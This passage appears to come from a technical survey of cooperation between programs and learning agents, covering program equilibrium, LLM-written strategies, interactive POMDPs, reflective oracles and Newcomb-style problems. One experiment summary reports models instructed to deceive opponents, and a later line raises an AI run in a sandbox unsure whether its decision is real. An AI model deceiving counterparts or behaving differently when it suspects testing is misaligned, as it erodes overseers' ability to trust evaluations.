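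DupocBot tolerates differences in wording that would defeat the identical-code program, but it still fails to recognise some cooperative programs. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open problem by showing that CupodBot is one of them. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, so it is DupocBot with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged throughout. The formal system treats the two actions symmetrically, so exchanging them in any proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore play opposite moves against each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so for every k, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. No proof that CupodBot cooperates is short enough for DupocBot to find.

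Löb's argument should also let DupocBot cooperate with FairBot. If DupocBot can prove that FairBot will cooperate, it cooperates, and then FairBot does too, whether or not FairBot simulates. So the statement "FairBot cooperates" would be true if it were provable, which is what the theorem requires. The formal system would have to cover programs that make random draws, and k would again have to be large.

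The table shows each program's move against four opponents.

| Opponent | Identical-code check | DupocBot with large k | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of itself | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Itself with a variable renamed | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Always cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Always defects | Defects | Defects | Defects, except with probability ε |

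FairBot's main practical advantage is that it works without analysing the opponent's code. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, while running the network is easy. Experience with real programs supports this. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analysing the code went so badly that the top three entries ignored it and played at random. The organisers of a later tournament built safe simulation of the opponent into the programming language.

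### Three or more players

FairBot's chain is manageable because each program runs at most one other. With three players, the obvious extension simulates both opponents with probability 1 − ε, so each run starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. At ε = 0.05, that average is 1.9, which leads to an average of more than 600 simulations at the tenth level. Cooper and colleagues show that for any ε below 1/2, the process has a positive probability of never halting. At ε = 0.05, it halts only about 5% of the time.

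Raising ε doesn't help much. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma that Cooper and colleagues use, no value of ε gives both a finite average running time and an equilibrium. Each cooperator gives 1 point to everyone, including herself, and a defector keeps 2 for herself, so all three get 3 if they cooperate. The average running time is finite only if ε is above 1/2, but then a constant defector gets 2 + 2ε against two programs that simulate everyone, which is more than 3.

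In this game, a program only needs to simulate one randomly chosen opponent and copy its move. If Ann defects with probability q, each of the others defects with probability q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε), because it simulated either her or someone who had simulated her. She gains q and loses 2q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε), so she doesn't benefit from defecting if ε is at most 1/3. This is the same limit as in the two-player game.

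Copying one opponent works here because defecting punishes everyone at once. It fails when a player has to punish a particular opponent. In another of Cooper and colleagues' games, players 2 and 3 can each give 3 points to everyone or keep 8, and player 1 can only transfer 3 points from one of them to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 defected unprovoked or to punish player 3.

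Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program set the depth of its simulations at the start. All the programs receive the same list of random numbers, and each reads the list until it reaches a number below ε. If that is the fourth number, the program simulates three rounds. It first simulates every player with the first three numbers removed from the list, so those copies start at the number below ε and simulate nothing. It then simulates every player with the first two numbers removed, and then with only the first removed. This produces a history of three rounds, in which each copy has access only to the rounds before its own. The program can then check who defected first and respond as it would in a repeated game. A copy has no information about how many rounds come after its own, so it can't detect that it is being simulated.

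The number of simulations still multiplies at each level, but most are duplicates. If the program stores and reuses each result, the average running time is finite and grows only polynomially as ε shrinks. With shared random numbers, these programs can reach any payoffs that the players could achieve by coordinating, as long as each player gets strictly more than the minimum the others could force on them. Cooper and colleagues compare the method to joint simulation, in which a device shows all the players the same simulated game.

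Without shared random numbers, each program draws its own depth, and the programs can't achieve some outcomes. Suppose three pirates can split 30 gold pieces evenly. If only one defects, that pirate gets 14 and the others get nothing. Pirates 1 and 2 would keep their 14 even if the others defected too, so the only way to punish them is for two pirates to hire a lawyer, who enforces a split that leaves everyone with 9. A defector therefore gains 4 if the others miss the defection and loses only 1 if they catch it.

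Let t be the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches at least three-quarters of the time, and suppose it defects whenever it gets that far. Pirate 2's program can detect this only if its own depth is at least t + 1, so the threat of the lawyer works only if it reaches that depth at least three-quarters of the time. But then pirate 2's program can defect whenever it gets as far as t + 1, and pirate 1's program would have to reach t + 2 at least three-quarters of the time to stop it. That contradicts the choice of t. Cooper and colleagues use this argument to show that programs that use their opponents' code only by running it cannot sustain full cooperation here, apart from some that exploit the halting rules. Simulators without shared randomness therefore cannot achieve Tennenholtz's full range of outcomes.

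Shared randomness isn't needed if each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's action. For example, in the game where player 1 moves points between the other two, full cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is below 1/6.

Simulating the other player twice is sometimes enough to remove the incentive to be greedy. In one of Cooper and colleagues' trust games, the first player can keep $3 or send it, which doubles it, and the second player can then be greedy and keep all $6 or be fair and return $4. If the first player simulates the second once and sends the money after a fair result, the second player can raise their average from $2 to $2.25 by being greedy a quarter of the time. If the first player simulates twice and requires two fair results, being greedy no longer raises the second player's average. Running the second player's program twice is safe here because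 it returns "fair" without simulating anyone.

### Language models as players

Recent experiments use language models instead of hand-written programs, though none of those described here is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between simulators. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models can read strategic code. They gave the models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' class names were hidden and 84% when every name was scrambled.

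Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play each other for ten rounds with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each of the ten runs had ten cycles, in which the models could read the opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. Some were told to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first cycle. After that they relied more on the history of play, and their code became simpler as the models settled on variants of tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. When the researchers simulated evolution among the three types, populations of non-deceptive agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. Reciprocity can sustain cooperation in a repeated game without anyone reading code, so these results give little evidence about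 whether models would find something like FairBot for a single game.

Lin and colleagues had o4-mini write and revise programs in response to the other player's code. The pairs quickly reached the best outcome in three simple coordination games, but their results in a food-gathering task were unstable, and some of the programs failed to run. Both players in the coordination games always received the same payoff, so neither was tempted to defect.

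Glass's experiment is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. Each of nine strategies is a short document in plain English. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads two of them and decides whether the first player shares 60 units equally with the second or takes everything. Every strategy plays both roles against every other and against itself. Glass's payoffs grow more slowly as the amounts rise, and over the two rounds they form a prisoner's dilemma. A player gets about 7.55 for taking from someone who shares, 6.87 if both share, 4.11 if both take and 3.43 for sharing with someone who takes.

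Mirror, which shares if and only if the other player would share with it, had the highest total, 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1 and always taking scored 40.4. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, made the same decision as the first in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases. The ranking depends on which strategies took part, as Glass acknowledges, and there were only nine documents. Mirror is the pure copying rule that never halts as a program, but the judging models had no trouble applying it. When Mirror met itself, the judge chose to share.

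### Who decides to cooperate

In the run traced above, Ann's program cooperates because a copy of Ben's did, and that copy cooperated because a copy of Ann's program drew the 5% case. With ε = 0.05, about 51% of her program's chains end in a copy of her own program and 49% in a copy of Ben's. Where the chain ends doesn't affect the outcome while the two programs are the same. But if Ben changes his blind move to "defect", Ann's program cooperates about 51% of the time and Ben's about 49%, because each cooperates only when its chain ends in a copy of Ann's program. Her program's move therefore depends on his code as well as hers, even though the two programs run separately and neither causes the other's move.

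Ann deserves credit for her program's cooperation, because she chose one that copies Ben's program and could have submitted one that ignores it. Her program's move also depends on Ben's, since it would defect 95% of the time if a constant defector replaced his program.

It is harder to find a goal in the program itself. FairBot's code doesn't include the payoffs. If the reward for defecting on a cooperator rose from 5 to 50, two FairBots would still cooperate, even though Ann would do better with a different program. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that program equilibrium requires the designers to be rational but leaves open how the program should reason. It is Ann, not the program, who prefers 3 points to 1 and who decided to rely on copying. Her program's output of "Cooperate" is no evidence that it values cooperation or wants anything from Ben. That would change if a learning system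 worked out for itself that it should use FairBot, as Conitzer and Oesterheld hope one could, because the system would then be choosing the rule for its own reasons.

In Glass's tournament, two Mirror documents are consistent with both players sharing and with both taking, so Glass attributes the result to the model that judges them rather than to either player. A judge that leaned toward taking instead could apply the same two documents just as faithfully and have both players take everything.

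## Two learners that must each contain a model of the other

FairBot and DupocBot need the opponent's source code. An agent without it has to learn the opponent's policy from the opponent's behaviour, and the opponent may be learning in the same way. Each agent's actions then depend on its model of the other, so each model has to include the other agent's model.

A guessing game shows one way to keep mutual modeling manageable. Each player in a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player ignores the others and picks at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player expects the others to guess 33 and picks 22, and a level-3 player picks 15. At higher levels, the guesses approach 0, the game's only Nash equilibrium.

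When Rosemarie Nagel ran this game in 1995, first-round guesses averaged about 37, with clusters near 33 and 22. Few people seemed to reason more than two or three steps, though guesses fell when the groups played again. Two-thirds of 37 is about 25, so a level-2 guess of 22 would have come close, while a level-3 guess of 15 would have missed by about 10. A player who reasoned all the way to 0 would have missed by about 25, as would someone who guessed 50. A guess of 22 doesn't show how deeply a player can reason, because someone capable of ten steps would still guess 22 if she expected everyone else to guess 33.

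### Adding the other agent to the state

The Recursive Modeling Method, which Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee described in 2000, gave software agents nested models of this kind. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) extends the method to agents that learn and plan over many steps. The paper starts from the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model of an agent that can't see the state of the world directly. The agent holds a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every observation. In this model, any other agent appears only as noise in how the state changes.

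An interactive POMDP replaces the state with an interactive state, which is a physical state plus a model of the other agent. The model consists of what the other agent has observed, how the world produces those observations, and a function that turns them into probabilities for the agent's actions. Some models are simple, such as one in which the other agent chooses at random among the available actions. In an intentional model, the other agent has beliefs and preferences and acts rationally on them. Its beliefs may include beliefs about the first agent.

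In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's example, two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The payoff is 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. An agent that listens hears the tiger's growl from the correct side 85% of the time. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door. An agent that looks one turn ahead opens a door only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is, because at 90% opening is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as listening. One growl makes it only 85% sure, but two from the same side make it 97% sure.

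In one comparison, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi treat the second agent as noise that opens each door with probability 0.1 every turn, so each turn has a 20% chance of reshuffling the tiger. A model of the second agent gives a better forecast. If that agent also starts with no information and looks one turn ahead, it can't be sure enough to open a door in the first two turns. In the third turn, it opens one if the two growls it heard came from the same side, which happens with probability 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75%. An agent that knows this can rely fully on its own first two growls at first, but should give them little weight after the third turn.

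This agent is at level 1, because its beliefs cover the physical state and level-0 models of the other agent. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats the other agent as noise. A level-2 agent's beliefs extend to level-1 models, and so on. The recursion always stops at level 0, so to find a level-2 agent's action, a planner first solves the level-0 models, uses the actions they predict to solve the level-1 models, and then uses those results to choose the action.

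With up to M models at each level, an agent at level l has to solve on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about 1,000 problems at level 3, each of them hard. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) represents the beliefs at every level by random samples, which reduces the computation needed to track beliefs but not the number of possible plans. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) notes that the beliefs in a method aimed at the plans instead grow exponentially in size with how far ahead the other agent plans.

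Even with unlimited computation, a level-k agent would consider only models of its rival up to level k − 1, so it would always assume the rival is simpler than itself. When two level-2 agents meet, each is wrong about the other, and neither can learn the right model, however much it observes. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi accept that their agents could fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent.

Adding levels doesn't help in matching pennies, where Ann and Ben each show one side of a coin. Ann wins if the sides match, and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose level-0 players show heads.

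| Level | Ann shows | Ben shows | Winner if both are at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Heads | Heads | Ann |
| 1 | Heads | Tails | Ben |
| 2 | Tails | Tails | Ann |
| 3 | Tails | Heads | Ben |
| 4 | Heads | Heads | Ann |

The pattern then repeats. Whichever level above 0 they share, one of them has predicted the other correctly and the other has not.

### The grain of truth problem

Agents would not need levels if their hypotheses included their rival's actual policy. Suppose Ann is a Bayesian learner, who assigns a prior probability to each policy Ben might be using and updates these probabilities after every round. Ben alternates between heads and tails. Ann gives this policy a 1% chance and gives a 99% chance to Ben flipping a fair coin. A fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing any particular sequence of ten results, so after ten rounds she is 91% sure that he alternates.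 If she had given alternation a prior probability of zero, no number of rounds would have raised it.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who learn like this in an infinitely repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium. Each player must know her own payoffs, play a best response to her beliefs, and give some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others actually do. The grain can be tiny. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) cites a bound on the learner's total prediction error that is proportional to log(1/w), where w is the prior probability of the truth, so cutting w from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the bound.

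The condition is hard to meet because Ben is learning too. His policy is a best response to his own beliefs about Ann, so her hypotheses must include best responses to the same kind of beliefs she holds. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs over that same set.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set of policies that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy cooperates until a certain round or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. One policy has no such round and defects only if the other player does. A Bayesian who considers only these policies will cooperate until she thinks the other player is about to defect and then defect forever, which is itself a policy in the set. If tit for tat is added to the set, the Bayesian's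 policy may no longer be in it. For example, after both players have defected, a Bayesian who suspects that the other player is playing tit for tat might cooperate once to restore cooperation, and no policy in the enlarged set does that.

Meulemans and colleagues explain why repairing this by adding the missing hypotheses never ends. If Ann's best response isn't among Ben's hypotheses, he can add it, but that changes his beliefs and possibly his own best response. Ann then has to add his new policy, which may change her best response.

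Another natural candidate, the set of all policies that a computer program could carry out, fails, as matching pennies shows. Suppose Ann's whole procedure, including her predictions about Ben, is a deterministic program. Ben's program can run hers and show the opposite side, so she loses every round. Ben's policy is computable, so if Ann's hypotheses covered every computable policy, she would eventually learn to predict him and start winning. She never does, so her hypotheses can't cover them all. Leike and colleagues observe that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and two agents can't each be more powerful than the other.

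Ann could avoid this by tossing a coin, but like the players in Bobble's game, she has a reason to randomise only if both options are worth exactly the same to her. Foster and Young used this point in 2001 to argue that rational players can't always learn to predict each other. Adding small random amounts to the payoffs makes the probability of an exact tie zero, so rational players don't randomise. Either they fail to predict each other, or one of them misses a chance to exploit a predictable opponent.

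### An oracle that can answer at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) supplied the tool that eventually solved the problem. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could settle. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?" T may toss coins and query the same oracle, even about itself. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

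Leike and colleagues illustrate this with a program designed to contradict the oracle. The program queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong because the program would never output 1, and one that always answered no would be wrong because the program would always output 1. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes with probability 1/2. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, in which case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

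Matching pennies works in the same way. Suppose Ann shows heads if the oracle answers that Ben is more likely than not to show heads, and Ben shows tails if it answers the same about Ann. If Ben's probability of heads were above 1/2, Ann would always show heads, so Ben would always show tails, which is a contradiction. If it were below 1/2, Ann would always show tails, so Ben would always show heads, which is also a contradiction. Ben's probability must therefore be exactly 1/2, and so must Ann's. Each forecasts the other correctly and plays a best response, so they are at the Nash equilibrium. Neither program tosses a coin, because the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

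FairBot must occasionally move without simulating its opponent to end its chain of simulations. With a reflective oracle, neither program runs the other, so no such chain arises. To estimate the probability that Ben's program outputs 1, Ann's program submits Ben's code to the oracle and repeatedly halves the range in which that probability could lie. Ten queries narrow the range to about 0.001, so Ann's program can predict Ben's accurately without containing a copy of it.

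No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers, but Leike and colleagues prove that a program can approach the answers of at least one such oracle. At stage k, their program takes the first k queries from a list of all possible queries, runs the programs they mention for k steps, and looks for answers that are consistent so far. If it finds none, it goes back to an earlier stage. Its answers converge on the oracle's, but nobody can tell at any stage how close they are.

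### Equal agents in each other's hypotheses

From Ann's point of view, Ben is part of the environment. Leike and colleagues let an agent's hypotheses cover every environment that a program with access to the oracle could produce. They show that the average of Ann's hypotheses, weighted by her prior, is also one of her hypotheses, and that a program with access to the oracle can play a best response to that average. Ann and Ben can therefore be equally powerful Bayesian learners who each include the other among their hypotheses.

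The oracle's random answers matter again when the agent chooses an action. Suppose Ann values heads at 0.6 and tails at 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. She writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.6 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.55 and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. It does, so she shows heads. If the two values were equal, the probability would be exactly 1/2, and the oracle would break the tie, at random if necessary. An ordinary program that estimates the two values ever more precisely might never determine that they are equal.

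This doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility results. Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that no set of policies can meet four conditions at once. One of them is that every randomising policy has a deterministic counterpart in the set, which only makes moves that the randomising policy makes with at least some fixed probability. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) explain in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the oracle's set breaks this condition. They construct a policy that, in round t, asks the oracle about the t-th program on a list of all programs and does the opposite of the answer. Every deterministic program is on the list, so each disagrees with this policy in at least one round. Foster and Young's argument fails for a different reason. It needs payoffs that can shift by arbitrary real numbers, which the set doesn't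 allow, and the oracle can influence the values of actions enough to make exact ties possible.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem also requires players to know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues show that without this knowledge, a grain of truth isn't enough. Suppose Ann and Ben play matching pennies without knowing the rules or even that another player exists. Ann keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and Ben always shows heads, so she wins two-thirds of the rounds and he wins the rest. Either of them could win every round by changing policy. But under each player's prior, any departure from the routine very likely means never winning again. They both therefore stick to the routine and never learn that this belief is false.

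Thompson sampling avoids the trap. A player who uses it picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again, so she sometimes tries actions that look bad on average. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players do this in any computable game, the probability that each player's policy is almost a best response approaches 1. The players may still be wrong about situations that never arise, and they no longer maximise expected reward according to their own beliefs.

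Leike and Taylor also co-wrote the 2025 paper, which corrects the 2016 one. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the earlier paper concentrated on unknown games and never fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which ordinary Bayesian players know the game. Wyeth and colleagues prove a solution by constructing a single policy that gives some weight to every policy in the set and can therefore stand for an unknown opponent. They also show that players don't need to know that their opponents are Bayesian, as the 2016 paper had claimed.

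The hardest assumption to defend is that all players use the same oracle. Suppose Ann and Ben both win if their coins match. It is consistent for both to show heads or for both to show tails, and the oracle's answers determine which they do. If each had a separate oracle, Ann's could lead her to show heads while Ben's led him to show tails. Sharing an oracle therefore gives the players some of the coordination they were supposed to learn. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify the assumption for people, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

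### Learners that predict themselves

So far, Ann's hypotheses have described only the world around her. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that also predict their own actions. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a program that generates the agent's actions and observations together. Ann can then use her own actions as evidence about agents like her, and their actions as evidence about herself.

Treating her own choice as evidence about Ben's can change what Ann does in a single prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose she thinks Ben will make the same choice as she does with probability q, whichever she picks. Her expected payoff is 3q if she cooperates and 5(1 − q) + q, or 5 − 4q, if she defects, so she cooperates if q is above 5/7. A learner who treats Ben's move as independent of her own always defects, however well she predicts him. Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents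 do resemble each other in this way when they share an origin, such as two AIs built from the same base model, or have arrived at similar solutions to the same task. Decision theorists who judge an action only by what it causes would reply that Ann's cooperation does not cause Ben to cooperate.

A prior that favours universes with short descriptions also favours universes with similar agents, because one piece of code can describe several of them. The resemblance therefore doesn't have to be assumed separately. A learner with such a prior starts out treating its own behaviour as evidence about its surroundings.

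Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent plays a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices. These beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent never takes. Ann might keep cooperating because she wrongly believes that Ben would match any defection, and she would never find out because she never defects. Convergence to an equilibrium based on the true similarities requires further conditions.

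For these agents to have a grain of truth, the universes they consider must include some that contain such agents. Meulemans and colleagues show that a reflective oracle can meet this requirement, and they propose an alternative called the reflective universal inductor. The inductor is a single predictor that averages over programs that can query its forecasts, so it can make predictions about agents that use it. If a program stops producing output, the inductor leaves the missing probability out of the average, whereas a reflective oracle may assign it arbitrarily. However, agents using the inductor must all start with the same prior and can make only a limited number of queries per action, so they can plan only a finite number of steps ahead. Reflective oracles allow different priors and unlimited planning.

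Meulemans and colleagues compare this predictor to the large models behind current AI agents, which also learn to predict actions and observations together. The proofs apply only to the ideal predictor, but the comparison suggests that it may be hard to test one of these agents by removing its model of a rival. If Ann's predictor uses the same code to describe her and Ben, removing her model of Ben also removes part of her model of herself.

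## A chooser who may be the predictor's copy

When Alice runs Bobble's AI in a sandbox, the AI has to decide without knowing whether anything real depends on its decision. Philosophers have mostly studied this position through Newcomb's problem. Ann faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take just the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box, and otherwise left the box empty.

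William Newcomb invented the problem to test his own ideas and said he would take only the opaque box, according to Benford (2010), who worked with him. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969 and found that people divided almost evenly.

The two answers follow from two theories of rational choice. In evidential decision theory (EDT), an action is as good as the results Ann would expect on learning that she had taken it. In causal decision theory (CDT), only the results that the action brings about count. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, trace the difference to a single term. Let K stand for the facts that Ann's action can't influence, such as whether the opaque box is full. In Newcomb's problem, their formulas for the value of an action a reduce to

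EDT: Σ Pr(K | a) · u(K, a)

CDT: Σ Pr(K) · u(K, a)

where the sums run over the possible facts K.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. An evidential reasoner expects $990,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing, so she takes only the opaque box. She would do the same at any accuracy above 50.05%. A causal reasoner gives the opaque box some probability x of being full, and x is the same whatever she does. She expects 1,000,000x dollars from one-boxing and $1,000 more from two-boxing, so she takes both boxes. If she knows that she reasons this way, she also expects the opaque box to be empty.

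### Original or copy

Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by running an exact copy of Ann. The copy sees the same boxes and thinks the same thoughts, so Ann can't tell whether she is the original or the copy. In a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson used this uncertainty to defend one-boxing without supposing that choices affect the past. Several researchers, including the statistician Radford Neal, proposed the argument independently, according to *Outside the Box*, an article from the physics research institute FQXi.

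Ann's best choice depends on her self-locating belief (which of the two instances she thinks she is). If she is the copy, her choice determines whether the predictor fills the box, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 more than two-boxing. If she is the original, the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and one-boxing costs her $1,000. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) give each possibility a credence (subjective probability) of 0.5. The expected value of one-boxing is then $499,500 higher than that of two-boxing (0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000).

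Ann is still reasoning causally, but she is now unsure what her action will cause. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever her credence that she is the copy is above 1 in 1,001. The argument assumes that she can't simulate the predictor herself.

### A predictor that is right 75% of the time

Cooper and colleagues next consider a less accurate predictor, which first tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random. If it lands tails, the predictor runs a copy of Ann and fills the box only if the copy one-boxes. Its forecast is therefore right 75% of the time. If Ann could commit in advance, she would one-box, since that brings $750,000 on average and two-boxing brings $251,000.

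Once she is standing in front of the boxes, she might be the original after heads, the original after tails, or the copy after tails. The Sleeping Beauty problem has the same structure. In that problem, a sleeper wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of the first waking. Philosophers disagree about how confident the sleeper should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

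A "halfer" reasons that Ann was certain to face the boxes at least once, so she learns nothing about the coin from facing them. The halfer gives heads a credence of 1/2 and splits the other half between the two positions after tails. A "thirder" imagines many repetitions of the game. A third of all the instances of Ann would be originals after heads, a third originals after tails and a third copies, so the thirder gives each position a credence of 1/3.

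| Ann's position | Halfing | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| Original, heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Original, tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Copy, tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |

A causal reasoner one-boxes whether they are a halfer or a thirder. The expected gain from one-boxing is 0.25 × 1,000,000 − 0.75 × 1,000, or $249,250, for a halfer and about $332,667 for a thirder.

The two views lead to different choices at higher stakes. Suppose the transparent box holds $400,000. In advance, Ann would still want to one-box, since that averages $750,000, against $650,000 for taking both boxes. When the time comes, a thirder expects to gain about $66,667 by one-boxing, so she follows the plan. A halfer gives too little weight to being the copy, so she expects to lose $50,000 by one-boxing and takes both boxes.

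Thirding matches the plan here because the game contains 1.5 instances of Ann on average, and the thirder's gain is the gain from planning in advance divided by 1.5. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that when others depend on an agent only through exact copies of her, a causal thirder can always follow the best advance policy.

This shows that thirding fits with causal reasoning, but not that a third is the right credence. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, considers the arguments for a credence of a third, including one based on betting, to be conclusive. The best-known difficulty for thirding comes from cosmology. Suppose one theory implies that the universe contains ten trillion intelligent species and an equally plausible one implies that it contains ten. A philosopher who favours theories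 in proportion to the number of observers they imply would prefer the first by a trillion to one, and almost no experiment could change her mind. Neal replies that the example supports no clear conclusion if the theories also disagree about the size of the universe.

### When it takes several copies

A predictor that runs one exact copy is an easy case. Cooper and colleagues ask whether Ann could treat anything that depends on her choice, such as a predictor or a twin, as if it ran copies of her. They describe the dependence with a function F that maps Ann's policy to the other party's policy. For the 75% predictor, if Ann one-boxes with probability p, the box is full with probability F(p) = 1/4 + p/2.

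Their harder example is a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora has to decide twice, and a drug stops her remembering the first time. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times, which is worth 3 to Dorothea. Dorothea always gains 2 by defecting. She believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

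F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Three copies reproduce this exactly, even though it looks nothing like a simulation. Suppose Theodora runs three copies of Dorothea each time she decides, then makes the majority's move with probability 5/6 and the opposite move with probability 1/6. Over two decisions, there are six copies of Dorothea and one original, so a thirder in Dorothea's position has credence 6/7 that she is a copy.

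A copy's vote matters only if the other two copies disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). In that case, voting to cooperate raises Theodora's chance of cooperating on that occasion by 2/3. This helps Dorothea only if Theodora also cooperates on the other occasion, which has probability F(p). Dorothea's expected gain from cooperating is therefore

6/7 × 3 × 2/3 × 2p(1 − p) × F(p) − 1/7 × 2.

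If Dorothea is certain she will cooperate, the other two copies never disagree with each other, so her vote cannot change the result and she should defect. A policy is ratifiable if an agent who expects to follow it has no causal reason to depart from it. Three policies are ratifiable here.

| Dorothea cooperates | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Never | 2.08 |
| About 36% of the time | 1.68 |
| About 88% of the time | 2.19 |

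The last of these is the best policy to commit to in advance, and the middle one is the worst. Cooper and colleagues prove that the best advance policy is always ratifiable when simulations can reproduce the dependence. They don't prove that a causal reasoner will find it, and here she could settle on the worst policy and see no reason to change.

The figure of 6/7 also depends on how Dorothea describes the situation. If Theodora ran a fourth copy each time and ignored it, the credence would rise to 8/9. The ratifiable policies would stay the same, because the extra copies have no influence.

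An exact model with N copies exists precisely when F is a polynomial of degree at most N in the probabilities of the agent's actions (here p and 1 − p), with no negative coefficients. The function 4p(1 − p) fails this test. It describes a twin who always cooperates if Dorothea tosses a fair coin and never cooperates if Dorothea is sure to defect. If this twin worked by running copies, she would have to defect whenever all the copies defected, because that is what she would see if Dorothea were sure to defect. But when Dorothea tosses a coin, the copies will sometimes all defect by chance, and the twin would then defect when she is supposed to cooperate.

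If F is merely continuous, simulations can come arbitrarily close to it. The twin runs many copies, records how often they cooperate, and applies F to that frequency. As the number of copies grows, the best policies for the approximate problem approach those for the real problem. If F is differentiable, a model that is accurate only for small departures from the agent's expected policy is enough to make the best advance policy ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues also give a version without copies, in which the agent's credence in being some other party grows with how strongly that party responds to her.

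The approach can fail when F is discontinuous. Suppose a predictor fills the opaque box only if Ann one-boxes with a probability of exactly 1/2. Her best policy is to toss a fair coin, but a causal reasoner is willing to do that only if both choices are worth the same to her. Her credence in being a copy would have to be exactly high enough to offset the $1,000 she gives up by one-boxing as the original. If the transparent box held $2,000, the coin toss would still be her best policy, but she would need a different credence to be indifferent. Her credence in being a copy shouldn't depend on how much money is in a box.

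Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems with a discontinuous F, the best advance policy isn't ratifiable under any theory of self-locating belief that meets two conditions. The agent must take seriously the possibility of being any exact copy that might exist, and she must give no credence to situations that can't arise. Their positive results also require the other parties to randomise independently each time they act.

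### Choosing for the original and the copy together

Under functional decision theory (FDT), Ann does not need to work out which instance she is. As Isaacs and Levinstein describe FDT, a decision procedure is an abstract object, like a computer program, that can run in several places. Ann considers what would happen if her procedure's output were "one box" and what would happen if it were "two boxes". The original and the copy run the same procedure, so both would give the same output. She gets $1,000,000 if the output is "one box" and $1,000 if it is "two boxes".

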